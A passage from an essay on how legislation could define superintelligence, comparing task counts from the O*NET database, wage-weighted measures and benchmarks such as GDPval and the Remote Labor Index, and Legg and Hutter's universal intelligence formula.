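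Equal weights have an odd effect here too. Software developers have 17 tasks, so they count 17 times in the total however many of them there are, and an occupation with 34 tasks would count twice as much. The importance ratings look like a remedy, but workers rate each task's importance to *their own* job. A rating of 4.5 for a cashier's task and 4.5 for an air traffic controller's doesn't make the two equally important to anyone else. Some tasks have no rating at all. *Who Delegates to AI* (2026), which matches tasks to instructions that programmers write for AI agents, could use only 17,951 of 18,797 statements for this reason and lost 26 occupations entirely. (Weighting by wages is a separate proposal.)

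### Deciding which tasks AI can do

Researchers have spent several years sorting these statements by what AI can do, so a regulator would have plenty of work to build on. The best-known early attempt is by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They called a task "exposed" if access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half without lowering the quality. Human annotators and GPT-4 each sorted 19,265 tasks into three main groups: not exposed, exposed to the model alone (written $E_1$ below), and exposed only with extra software built on the model ($E_2$). If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are shares of all tasks, total exposure is

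$$E_1 + k\,E_2$$

where $k$ is the credit for software that may not exist yet. With $k = 0$, about 15 percent of tasks were exposed. With $k = 1$, the figure was between 47 and 56 percent. The later version of *GPTs are GPTs* in the journal *Science* estimates that 1.8 percent of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces, and just over 46 percent once current and likely future software counts as well.

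These figures don't measure whether a system outperforms people. A spreadsheet more than halves the time that many accounting tasks take, but nobody would say it outperforms accountants. The value of $k$ still matters to a law, because someone must decide whether a system has a capability when using it would require new software. The Sanders-Casar bill seems closer to $k = 1$, since it also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach the required level.

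More recently, *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scored all 19,265 tasks in an earlier release of the database on whether a frontier model with ordinary tools can do the task, as stated, to a professional standard. This is nearly the yes-or-no score that the bills need, but a professional standard is not quite the same as human performance, and the scores are judgments based on the wording of each task, not test results.

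Estimates of how much time AI would save on job tasks depend heavily on the method. Wan and colleagues had a language model play the part of a worker, break each task into steps and estimate how much time a chatbot would save on each step. They compared the results with those of a simpler method, applied to the same database, in which a model rates the whole task against a list of things AI can supposedly do. For a restaurant host taking reservations, the simpler method gave a saving of 80 to 100 percent and the step-by-step method gave 0 to 25 percent, partly because the chatbot had no connection to the restaurant's systems. Across 857 occupations, the share with at least half their tasks exposed (here, a time saving of 25 percent or more) was 68.7 percent by the simpler method and 46.6 percent by the step-by-step method.

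The best evidence comes from people who graded AI's actual work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave 41 language models 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks from the database. Workers with relevant experience provided more than 60,000 ratings, judging how a manager would see each answer on a scale from 1 to 9. Averaged over all the models, 60 percent of answers were rated good enough to use without edits, 49.7 percent at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent better.

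The last two figures show how much "match or exceed" differs from "exceed", because matching an average worker on these tasks was nearly twice as common as beating one. Neither figure describes today's best systems, because the study includes many small and old models and its data end in the third quarter of 2025. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the frontier models in the study went from about 60 percent usable answers to over 70 percent in little more than a year.

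Mertens and colleagues tested only tasks that involve text and on which GPT-4 had predicted a time saving of at least 10 percent. This screening makes sense for a study of automation, but it excludes many tasks that AI would probably fail. If a regulator kept the other task statements in the denominator and scored them all as losses, the 27 percent would fall to about 10 percent. That figure would understate AI's ability, because it would count as losses some tasks that passed the screening but were left out of the sample, and it would count roofing as a cognitive failure.

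Screening also distorts comparisons between jobs. The models' rate of usable answers was highest in installation, maintenance and repair (69.0 percent) and lowest in law (49.8 percent). But screening had removed almost everything a mechanic does by hand, whereas most legal work is text, so the gap does not mean the models were better at a mechanic's job than at a lawyer's.

Researchers have also measured what people use AI for. This avoids guesswork about what AI can do, but it is a poor basis for a ban. Wan and colleagues found little or no Claude use for 79.4 percent of the tasks on which they expected AI to save at least a quarter of the time. In *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), a measure based on Claude use has a median of zero across 756 occupations. People may leave a capable system unused because of privacy rules, cost or habit. An unreleased system has no customers, so it would score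 zero however capable it was. A ban on development is aimed at such systems.

### Separating mental work from physical work

The bills refer to cognitive performance, but the database covers physical work as well, and many of its task statements combine the two. For example, a nurse who operates diagnostic equipment has to handle the machine and the patient and understand the readings.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026) rates 17,951 tasks on how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A preliminary test gives a zero to any task that requires substantial physical involvement. That would be wrong for a law about cognitive tasks, because the physical tasks would stay in the denominator and count as losses. Suppose a third of all tasks are physical and a system wins 60 percent of the others. Its share is 60 percent if the regulator removes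 the physical tasks and 40 percent if they stay in as zeros, so the method would decide whether the system had won "most" tasks.

Removing every mixed task also has a drawback, because it removes the thinking those tasks involve. A surgeon's diagnosis in the operating room is cognitive work by any ordinary meaning. A regulator could instead rewrite mixed statements to cover only the mental part, as *The AI Skills Shift* does when it tests the cognitive and communicative side of each of the database's 35 skills with written exercises. That is probably the best solution, but rewriting thousands of statements would create a new list, and a company could challenge any line of it.

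### Work that the database leaves out

The database describes only paid, lawful work that people in the United States already do, and it has no task list for 93 of its 1,016 occupations. Most of the 93 are military jobs or catch-all titles for workers who don't fit another category. A test based on these lists would therefore omit military planning, which seems relevant to whether a system could overpower its makers.

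It also leaves out whatever people do without pay, such as studying for a degree, raising children or organizing a political campaign. Many of these activities overlap with paid work. Childcare workers do some of what parents do, and a campaign volunteer's work resembles that of a public relations specialist. But the parts with no paid counterpart, such as deciding how to bring up a child over eighteen years, are among the longest and most open-ended things people do, and an AI system with uneven abilities could still fail at them.

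The list also omits crimes, because it covers only lawful occupations. Lawful jobs do involve some of the same abilities. For example, a penetration tester breaks into computer networks with the owner's permission, and a system that excels at this could presumably do it without permission. But the list doesn't include tasks such as defrauding pensioners or planning a coup, which matter more to the purpose of a ban than most of the 18,838 tasks it does include.

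Work that nobody does yet is the hardest to include. The database has a file of emerging tasks, with 338 new and revised statements that workers may rate in future surveys, but a task can stay on the list only if people who do the job recognize it. A task that only a superhuman system could perform would never meet that requirement. If AI takes over a task completely, workers will also stop marking it as relevant, and the count will omit one of AI's clearest successes.

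These gaps would hardly affect the verdict on an AI that beat people at nearly all the listed mental tasks, since it would be surprising if that AI then failed at studying or running a campaign. They matter for a system that scores modestly on ordinary jobs but is extremely good at something off the list, such as manipulating voters. A definition based on a count of job tasks could fail to cover that system, as could one based on the ten-domain score.

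Defenders of the database can reply that a regulator could fill its gaps from other sources. In the American Time Use Survey, the government asks people how they spent the previous day, including time on childcare, study and volunteering. The European Union has its own classification of occupations and skills, ESCO. A regulator could add entries from both and weight each activity by the hours people spend on it.

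This would work reasonably well for unpaid work and for jobs in other countries. Time-use categories are broad, so somebody would have to write task statements for activities like parenting or study and find people to rate them, but the program already does both for hundreds of jobs. Foreign databases would add fewer new tasks than their size suggests, because an accountant in Lyon and one in Chicago do many of the same things under different rules. The regulator would have to merge the duplicates, and merging tasks changes the count, as splitting them does.

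The regulator would also have to decide how much weight to give paid and unpaid work. Suppose a system wins 60 percent of the paid tasks and 20 percent of the unpaid ones. It scores 52 percent overall if paid work has a weight of 0.8, and 40 percent if the weight is 0.5. Weighting tasks by hours spent is one principled method, but it gives a lot of weight to household chores and very little to rare decisions such as whether to go to war.

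Neither source covers crime or work beyond human ability, because people don't report fraud to a government interviewer and can't report doing things that nobody does. A regulator could add such tasks by hand, such as tests of cyberattack and large-scale persuasion, and probably should for a law about superintelligence. But officials would choose these tasks with a particular danger in mind, and the tasks would lack the survey evidence and neutral origin that made the database attractive.

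## Counting tasks by their economic value

Employers pay much more for designing a bridge than for catching typing errors, and a law could weight the two tasks accordingly. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A legislator could define superintelligence the same way, with a higher threshold.

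The Charter's wording is ambiguous. Value might be only a filter, so that all paid work is on the list and each task counts once. Or it might be a weight, so that "most" means more than half of the money paid for work. Weighting distinguishes this proposal from a plain count of job tasks.

The main advantage of counting tasks by their economic value is that nobody has to invent the weights. They can be based on wages, which employers and workers set in millions of separate bargains and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes by occupation. A legislator would find it hard to adjust these figures so that the definition covered one company or exempted another. A job's total weight also stays the same however finely a regulator divides it into tasks.

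Weighting tasks by wages also fits one of the harms a ban is meant to prevent. The Future of Life Institute's statement lists human economic obsolescence among its concerns, along with loss of control and extinction. If lawmakers worry that people will no longer be able to earn a living, the share of the national payroll that an AI could take over reflects that concern much more closely than the share of task statements it could complete.

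### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have already tried to make a contract depend on this sort of definition. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI insisted on regaining exclusive rights to its technology once it achieved AGI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. The definition in OpenAI's Charter was too vague to settle when that had happened. Willison (2026) traces the clause's later history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

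In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a profit test. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In The Decoder's summary of the same report, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. If profit was the only test, a very popular chatbot could have counted as AGI.

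Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it depends on more than what a system can do. If three companies sell equally capable systems, competition pushes prices down and customers keep most of the gain. An unreleased system has neither usage nor profit to measure. And because the test was whether the systems *could* generate $100 billion, somebody would have had to accept a forecast or wait for years of sales, which would be too late for a ban on development.

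In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and its share of OpenAI's revenue (about 20 percent, according to Reuters) until the panel verified AGI. The announcement didn't define AGI or specify what the panel should measure, although billions of dollars a year would depend on the panel's decision.

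Under the current terms, announced on April 27, 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to other companies too. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies.

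The Reuters column, written before that change, compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which help insurers pay for hurricanes and other disasters. After bitter disputes over what early bonds covered, the industry moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. "Economically valuable work" has no comparable measure, because it is unclear which humans the system must outperform, whether anyone can tell that it does so before businesses start using it, and what many jobs are worth.

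The companies had other reasons to simplify their deal, such as giving OpenAI more freedom to sell through other cloud providers, so dropping the clause doesn't prove that value is impossible to measure. But they could replace the test with a date, which a ban on superintelligence can't do.

### GDPval

The best-known test of AI on valuable work is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started from the whole US economy and narrowed it down:

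1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of GDP.
2. In each sector, they picked about five occupations with the highest total wages among those that are mostly digital. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted each occupation's O*NET tasks into digital and non-digital. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of the total, after weighting by workers' ratings of relevance, importance and frequency.
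3. They recruited professionals from the resulting 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on their own work.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and reviewers checked each one at least three times.

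Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of the tasks for grading, five per occupation. Professionals from the same occupation ranked a human's work and a model's work without labels. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok's work occasionally included its own name. Human graders agreed with each other 71 percent of the time.

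The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time. It did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. Ties would count under a "match or exceed" law, so Claude was 2.4 percentage points short of half.

GDPval uses economic value to choose its 44 occupations but not to weight its results. Each occupation counts for about 2.3 percent of the score, however much its workers earn in total. A regulator could calculate a weighted score, because Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated each task's dollar value by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage.

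Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year of the roughly $10 trillion in US wages. If a regulator counted all other paid work as losses for the AI, a system with a perfect GDPval score would score only about 30 percent.

More recent results are harder for a regulator to use. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has adapted the tasks into a benchmark called GDPval-AA, which rates models by Elo, a chess system that ranks players by whom they beat. In September 2026, the firm rated OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra took about half as many steps per task, which may partly explain its lower rating. On the usual Elo scale, the older model would win about 56 percent of comparisons between the two. These ratings help a customer choose a model, but they don't show how often either one beats a professional.

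### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, a month after GDPval came out, the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test on which AI did far worse. Its tasks come mostly from past work bought from freelancers rather than from new commissions.

The researchers began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories whose work involves physical labor, takes a long time to judge (such as improving a website's search ranking) or couldn't be displayed in their grading software. They then recruited 358 experienced freelancers and paid $41 on average for each sample of earlier work. They added some projects from elsewhere and, after several rounds of checking, had 240 projects in 23 categories, including video games, architecture, product design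 and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and input files. Three evaluators then decide by majority vote whether its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work.

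Manus, the best agent, produced passing work on 2.5 percent of projects, or six out of 240. GPT-5 did so on 1.7 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8 percent. The evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI work, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the brief called for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

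The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GDPval, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Two people who each passed a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree about 95 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves, and a court would mostly see the close cases.

### Why the two results differ

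GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were in both studies, so a sudden change in AI can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the different kinds of work tested. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, which language models do well. Their own projects include much more design, video and 3D modeling, where the agent has to look at what it has made and fix the mistakes.

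The size of the job probably matters as much. GDPval tasks take seven hours on average, while a Remote Labor Index project takes about four times as long and fails if any important part is wrong. Suppose a project has five parts, and a model gets each one right 47.6 percent of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole project with probability

$$0.476^5 \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 percent. The near match with Manus's score is a coincidence, since nobody has divided the projects into five equal parts, but it shows that a model can be close to human level on pieces of work and close to zero on whole projects.

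The pass standards also differ. A GDPval grader ranks two pieces of work, but the better one can still be faulty enough for a client to reject. The Remote Labor Index requires work that a client would accept.

Both tests leave out dealing with clients and working in a team, which take up a large part of many well-paid jobs. Mazeika and colleagues caution that an AI with a perfect score might still be worse than people at types of work their test doesn't cover.

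All these scores are more than a year old, and current models are much stronger. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own staff.

### One set of results, three shares

Neither study's main score weights tasks by value. To see what weighting does, suppose an economy has only five tasks, and an AI system is better than people at three of them.

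| Task | AI wins? | Hours a year (millions) | Hourly wage | Total wages ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customers' questions | Yes | 400 | $20 | 8.0 |
| Check records | Yes | 250 | $20 | 5.0 |
| Translate documents | Yes | 50 | $30 | 1.5 |
| Manage projects | No | 200 | $60 | 12.0 |
| Advise patients | No | 100 | $100 | 10.0 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | | **36.5** |

The system's share depends on the weights:

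- By number of tasks, it wins 3 out of 5, or 60 percent.
- By hours worked, it wins 700 million out of 1,000 million, or 70 percent.
- By wages, it wins $14.5 billion out of $36.5 billion, or 40 percent.

A law that defines "most" as more than half would cover this system if it counted tasks or hours, but not if it counted wages. The wage share is the lowest of the three because the system is good at the badly paid work. For a system that was better at law and programming than at answering the phone, the wage share would probably be the highest.

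The Remote Labor Index shows the same effect with real data, because Mazeika and colleagues recorded what each project cost. The right-hand column gives the value of each agent's completed projects as a share of the $143,991 maximum.

| Agent | Share of projects | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
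| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Every agent scores lower by dollar value than by number of projects, because the projects they completed were mostly cheap ones. Grok 4 is ahead of GPT-5 by number of projects but behind it by value. Each completed four or five projects, so a single expensive project could reverse their order by value.

The right weight depends on the harm legislators have in mind. Hours are a rough guide to how many people could lose their work, and wages show how much income they could lose. Wages also reflect things that have little to do with a task's importance, such as licensing rules, union strength and how many other people can do the job.

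Output is a third possible measure, but it includes income that nobody earns by working. Real estate is one of GDPval's nine sectors largely because GDP includes rent, even the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. An AI that replaced every real estate agent would take over only a small part of that sector's output.

So the market supplies the numbers, but a drafter still has to choose which numbers to use.

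### When AI makes a task cheap

Even if everybody agreed to use spending as the weight, the weights would change as AI spread. Let $p_t$ be the price of an hour's worth of task $t$ and $q_t$ the quantity people buy. In the general template, the system's share is then

$$\frac{\sum_t p_t\, q_t\, b_t}{\sum_t p_t\, q_t}$$

where $b_t$ again marks the tasks the system wins. A system that does a task well and cheaply will push down $p_t$. If people don't buy much more of the task in response, total spending on it falls, and so does its weight.

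In the five-task example, suppose AI cuts the price of the three tasks it wins by 95 percent, and customers buy twice as much of each. Spending on those tasks falls from $14.5 billion to $1.45 billion, while spending on the other two stays at $22 billion. The system's share of the total drops from 40 percent to 6 percent, though it is as capable as before.

Now suppose a new version of the system is also better than doctors at advising patients, a task on which people spend $10 billion.

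| | Spending on tasks AI wins | Total spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | $24.5 billion | $36.5 billion | 67% |
| New weights | $11.45 billion | $23.45 billion | 49% |

A "most" law would cover the system with the old weights but not with the new ones. If the price of medical advice then falls in the same way, the system's share by current spending drops to 17 percent, even though it wins four tasks out of five. AI could master one task after another while its share stayed below half until it mastered the last one. Something similar happened in farming. American farms employed about 40 percent of workers in 1900 and employ less than 2 percent today, although people still need food.

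The weights can also move the other way. If the price of the original three tasks falls by 95 percent and people buy 40 times as much, spending on them doubles to $29 billion. The system's share rises from 40 to 57 percent, and it becomes legally superintelligent because people spent more on tasks it could already do.

Another problem with weighting tasks by wages or hours is that a task's weight falls to zero when machines take it over completely, because people no longer work on it or get paid for it. This happens even if customers spend more on the task than ever.

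Statisticians call this an index-number problem and face it whenever they measure inflation. They can price the basket of goods that people bought in an earlier year, which gives a Laspeyres index, or the basket people buy now, which gives a Paasche index. The results differ because people change what they buy when prices change. A common compromise is the Fisher index, the square root of the product of the two results. The Fisher index of the 67 and 49 percent above is 57 percent, so a law that used it would cover the system. But no theorem shows that this compromise is the right test for superintelligence, and a company just above the threshold would argue for current weights.

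Old weights seem better suited to a ban, because they don't forget what AI has already mastered. Mazeika and colleagues use a fixed basket for a measure they call "autoflation", the fall in the cost of completing the same projects when each client uses the cheapest method that works:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \min(\text{human cost},\ \text{AI cost})}{\sum \text{human cost}}$$

If an AI fails a project, the AI's cost for that project counts as infinite, so the sum uses the human price. For example, a basket might contain a $200 logo and an $800 building design. If an AI can produce an acceptable logo for $10 but can't design the building, the basket's cost falls from $1,000 to $810, and autoflation is 19 percent. The baseline still counts the logo at its original $200, however cheap logos become.

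A fixed basket also needs a base year, which market prices don't determine. If the base year came before AI translation was common, for example, translators' work would have a larger weight than it would with a current base year. Kinds of work that appear after the base year would have no weight.

### Skills that nobody pays for

A wage measures what somebody will pay to have a task done, but not what others would pay to prevent it. Employers don't openly hire people to deceive safety inspectors or take control of a government, so these skills have a weight of zero or close to it, though many supporters of a ban fear them most. Counting similar lawful work helps very little. If authorized computer break-ins earned one thousandth of all wages, the ability to get into any network in the world would add a tenth of a percentage point to a system's score.

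A reasonable defense of counting tasks by their economic value is that it would catch a system that could take over most paid work. Such a system would be dangerous even if it had no special talent for deception, because governments, armies and banks all depend on paid work, and people who can no longer earn a living have less power to strike, bargain or fund a campaign. Like a plain count of job tasks, a count by value would still miss a system whose one great strength was manipulating officials.

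How much that matters depends on the rest of the law. The Sanders-Casar bill has a separate condition for systems that can disempower humanity, so a value-weighted count would only need to cover general capability. Under S. 2938, a system must meet the "most domains or tasks" condition as well as the others, so a manipulative system that scored 30 percent by value would fall outside the definition.

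Another way of measuring value comes closer to capturing the dangerous skills, more or less by accident. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that choosing test domains by their share of GDP or from O*NET is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models pay for themselves. Their benchmark therefore leaves out government, real estate and insurance, and includes cybersecurity, biology and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). When they released the benchmark in November 2026, the best model scored 12 percent.

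A safety regulator might well prefer that list to GDPval's. But the list relies on a forecast of where AI companies' customers will spend their money, so it gives up the main advantage of market weights, that nobody has to invent them. Changing the list also affects which model looks best. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, whereas Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the firm's own mix of tests.

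### Narrow products that earn billions

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their ten-domain score as a measure of "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and leave economic measurement to other work. Dan Hendrycks is also a senior author of *Remote Labor Index*, so he evidently thinks the economic side is worth measuring separately. One good reason to separate the two is that narrow products, such as search engines and spreadsheet programs, can earn billions without being superintelligent.

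This is a serious objection to a profit test like the one in the 2023 Microsoft agreement. It has much less force against a count that weights each task by its economic value but still requires the system to beat people at the task. A spreadsheet beats people at arithmetic but not at nearly everything else that employers pay for, so its score is low however many copies its owner sells.

Mazeika and colleagues go further, arguing that success across paid work is a sign of general ability. A calculator replaced people whose job was to calculate, but it couldn't do the jobs they took next. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having been trained just to pass the test, would probably have enough general skill to learn new jobs as they appeared. This argument seems right for a system that can do nearly everything, but it is less convincing at a threshold of one half.

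A threshold of one half is a problem because wages are concentrated in a few tasks. In the five-task economy, a system that could only manage projects and advise patients would win two tasks out of five and 60 percent of the wages. A legislator could exclude this narrow system by requiring a majority both by number of tasks and by value, but that would also exclude the system that wins three tasks and 70 percent of the hours but only 40 percent of the wages.

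## Counting over all possible tasks

An AI that could only manage projects and advise patients won most of the wages in the five-task economy, though few people would call it superintelligent. The same problem affects any finite list of tasks. A developer who knows the list can train a system on those tasks and neglect everything else, so a high score is a poor guide to what else the system can do.

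A finite list also leaves out tasks its drafters didn't think of. Hardly anyone in 2015 would have listed supervising a team of AI coding agents, which is now ordinary work for many programmers.

An open-ended task set avoids both problems and comes closer to what most people mean by "superintelligence." Generality separates a superintelligence from a large collection of narrow systems. Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable chess player if the rules changed, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers had reworked it. A company could outperform humans at every task on a list of a thousand by assembling a thousand systems like Deep Blue, one for each task, but it couldn't do that if the list had no end.

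The chess example comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Legg and Hutter set out their universal intelligence measure.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well the agent is doing. A chess game, an exam and a job all qualify, so an environment is a task in the sense of the general template. An agent's universal intelligence is

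$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action in light of everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person at a keyboard.
- $\mu$ is an environment.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. It corresponds to the graded score in the template.
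- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment on a fixed computer, the *reference machine*.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Two small games show how $K$ works. In both, the agent presses one of two buttons, up or down, each round. A correct press earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the total can't exceed 1.

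In the alternation game, a variation on one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the correct button is always the one the agent didn't press last time. In the code game, the correct presses follow a list of 100 ups and downs that somebody made by tossing a coin.

A program for the alternation game needs only one short rule. A program for the code game has to contain the whole list, which takes about 100 more bits, because a typical random list has no shorter description. If $K$ is 30 for the alternation game, it is about 130 for the code game, so the alternation game weighs about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, times as much.

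An agent that looks for patterns will soon get every press right in the alternation game. No agent can learn the code, because the entries so far contain no information about the next one.

Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score lower on this measure than a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation, because such a learner can make some progress on almost any task. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which no computer can run. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and plans accordingly.

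### Why equal weights don't work

A legislator who questions giving simple tasks more weight cannot weight every task equally instead, because there are infinitely many tasks. Any equal weight above zero would make the total infinite, and a weight of zero would make the total zero.

Equal weights are possible for a finite number of tasks, but they can make the count useless. A code game with only three entries, each up or down, has eight possible codes. At each step, half of the codes that fit what the agent has seen so far continue with up and half with down. Every strategy therefore averages 1.5 correct presses over the eight codes, whether the agent looks for patterns, always presses up or presses at random.

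David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general version for search problems in 1997, as one of their "no free lunch" theorems. They considered every possible way of assigning values to a finite set of options and gave each equal weight. On average, all search methods that never try the same option twice do equally well. If a law gave every possible task equal weight, no system would be superintelligent if the law required AI to exceed people, and every system would be, even one that guessed at random, if the law only required AI to match them.

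Real problems have patterns, so a useful measure has to favor tasks with patterns. Legg and Hutter do this by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. They point out that intelligence tests already reward its use. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and gives 58 as the next term.

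*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

The weights suit a law less well than they suit a theory of learning. A realistic simulation of a hospital would need a very long program, and every extra 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of plain text) divides the weight by roughly $10^{301}$. Any single hospital, court case or cyberattack would therefore have almost no weight compared with the button games.

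The weights also weaken the case for an endless list. Because their total is finite, some finite collection of environments accounts for 99 percent of it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. Under that version, an agent can come as close as it likes to AIXI's score by copying AIXI's early moves from a stored table. An agent could therefore, in principle, be prepared by rote even for this test, although nobody has a general way to work out the table.

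### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter reply that this hardly matters, because a program for one machine will run on another with a translator, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to $K$. But a small change in $K$ can greatly change a task's weight. If the translator takes 50 bits, the weight can change by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion.

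Leike and Hutter proved how much damage this can do. Their result uses two technical terms. A *computable policy* is any way of acting that a program can follow. A *universal mixture*, written $\xi$, combines all the environments in their class with weights that are all above zero and add up to no more than 1. Different reference machines give different mixtures. The theorem is that for every computable policy $\pi$ and every number $\varepsilon > 0$, some universal mixture $\xi'$ satisfies

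$$\Upsilon_{\xi'}(\pi) > \overline{\Upsilon}_{\xi'} - \varepsilon$$

where $\overline{\Upsilon}_{\xi'}$ is the highest score that any policy can approach under the same mixture. In other words, for any program at all, there are weights under which it comes within a hair of the top score.

An agent that does nothing can get a nearly perfect score if the weights are chosen to favor it. For example, one environment might give the full reward for as long as the agent sits still, and no reward ever again once it moves. If this environment gets 99 percent of the weight and the other 1 percent is divided among all environments in their old proportions, every task still counts for something, but the idle agent scores at least 0.99 out of 1. Leike and Hutter show that the same method can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. They conclude that the measure,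 which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so a legislator could not rely on one to rule out contrived machines like this. Leike and Hutter agree that the rigged machines are unnatural, but they describe an attempt by Markus Müller in 2010 to define a natural one that failed because the calculation has no solution.

Even if a definition requires a short translator to and from some standard machine, somebody still has to choose that machine. A rigged machine can also have short translators. By Leike and Hutter's figures, running ordinary programs on one kind of rigged machine takes only about 7 extra bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

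A legislature could name an ordinary programming language in the statute before anyone built the system in question. This would stop a regulator or a company from choosing weights to suit a known system, but it wouldn't ensure that the weights were right.

Even then, nobody could calculate the score. Finding a program for an environment shows that $K$ is *at most* that program's length. Proving that no shorter program exists would require knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and no general method can establish that. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and accept that this makes a practical test hard to build. The formula also doesn't include a human score, so a statute would have to supply one for comparison. A judge could use the measure to explain what generality means,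 but not to decide whether someone had broken the law.

### How Google DeepMind uses the measure

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026) treats the measure more modestly. The report is by 14 researchers, including Legg and Hutter, most of them at Google DeepMind. They use the measure to give "some grounding" to looser definitions of AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence). Because it is a continuous scale of intelligence, they don't need to set an exact threshold. They concede that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and that performance averaged over all computable worlds may be the wrong thing to measure in ours.

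They suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could narrow it to tasks of "current and future human interest". This could mean dropping the other tasks or only giving them less weight. If they were dropped, AIXI would lose many of its mathematical guarantees, which a legislator could accept. The word "future" is a bigger problem, because it includes tasks that nobody has thought of yet, and a tester can't set those.

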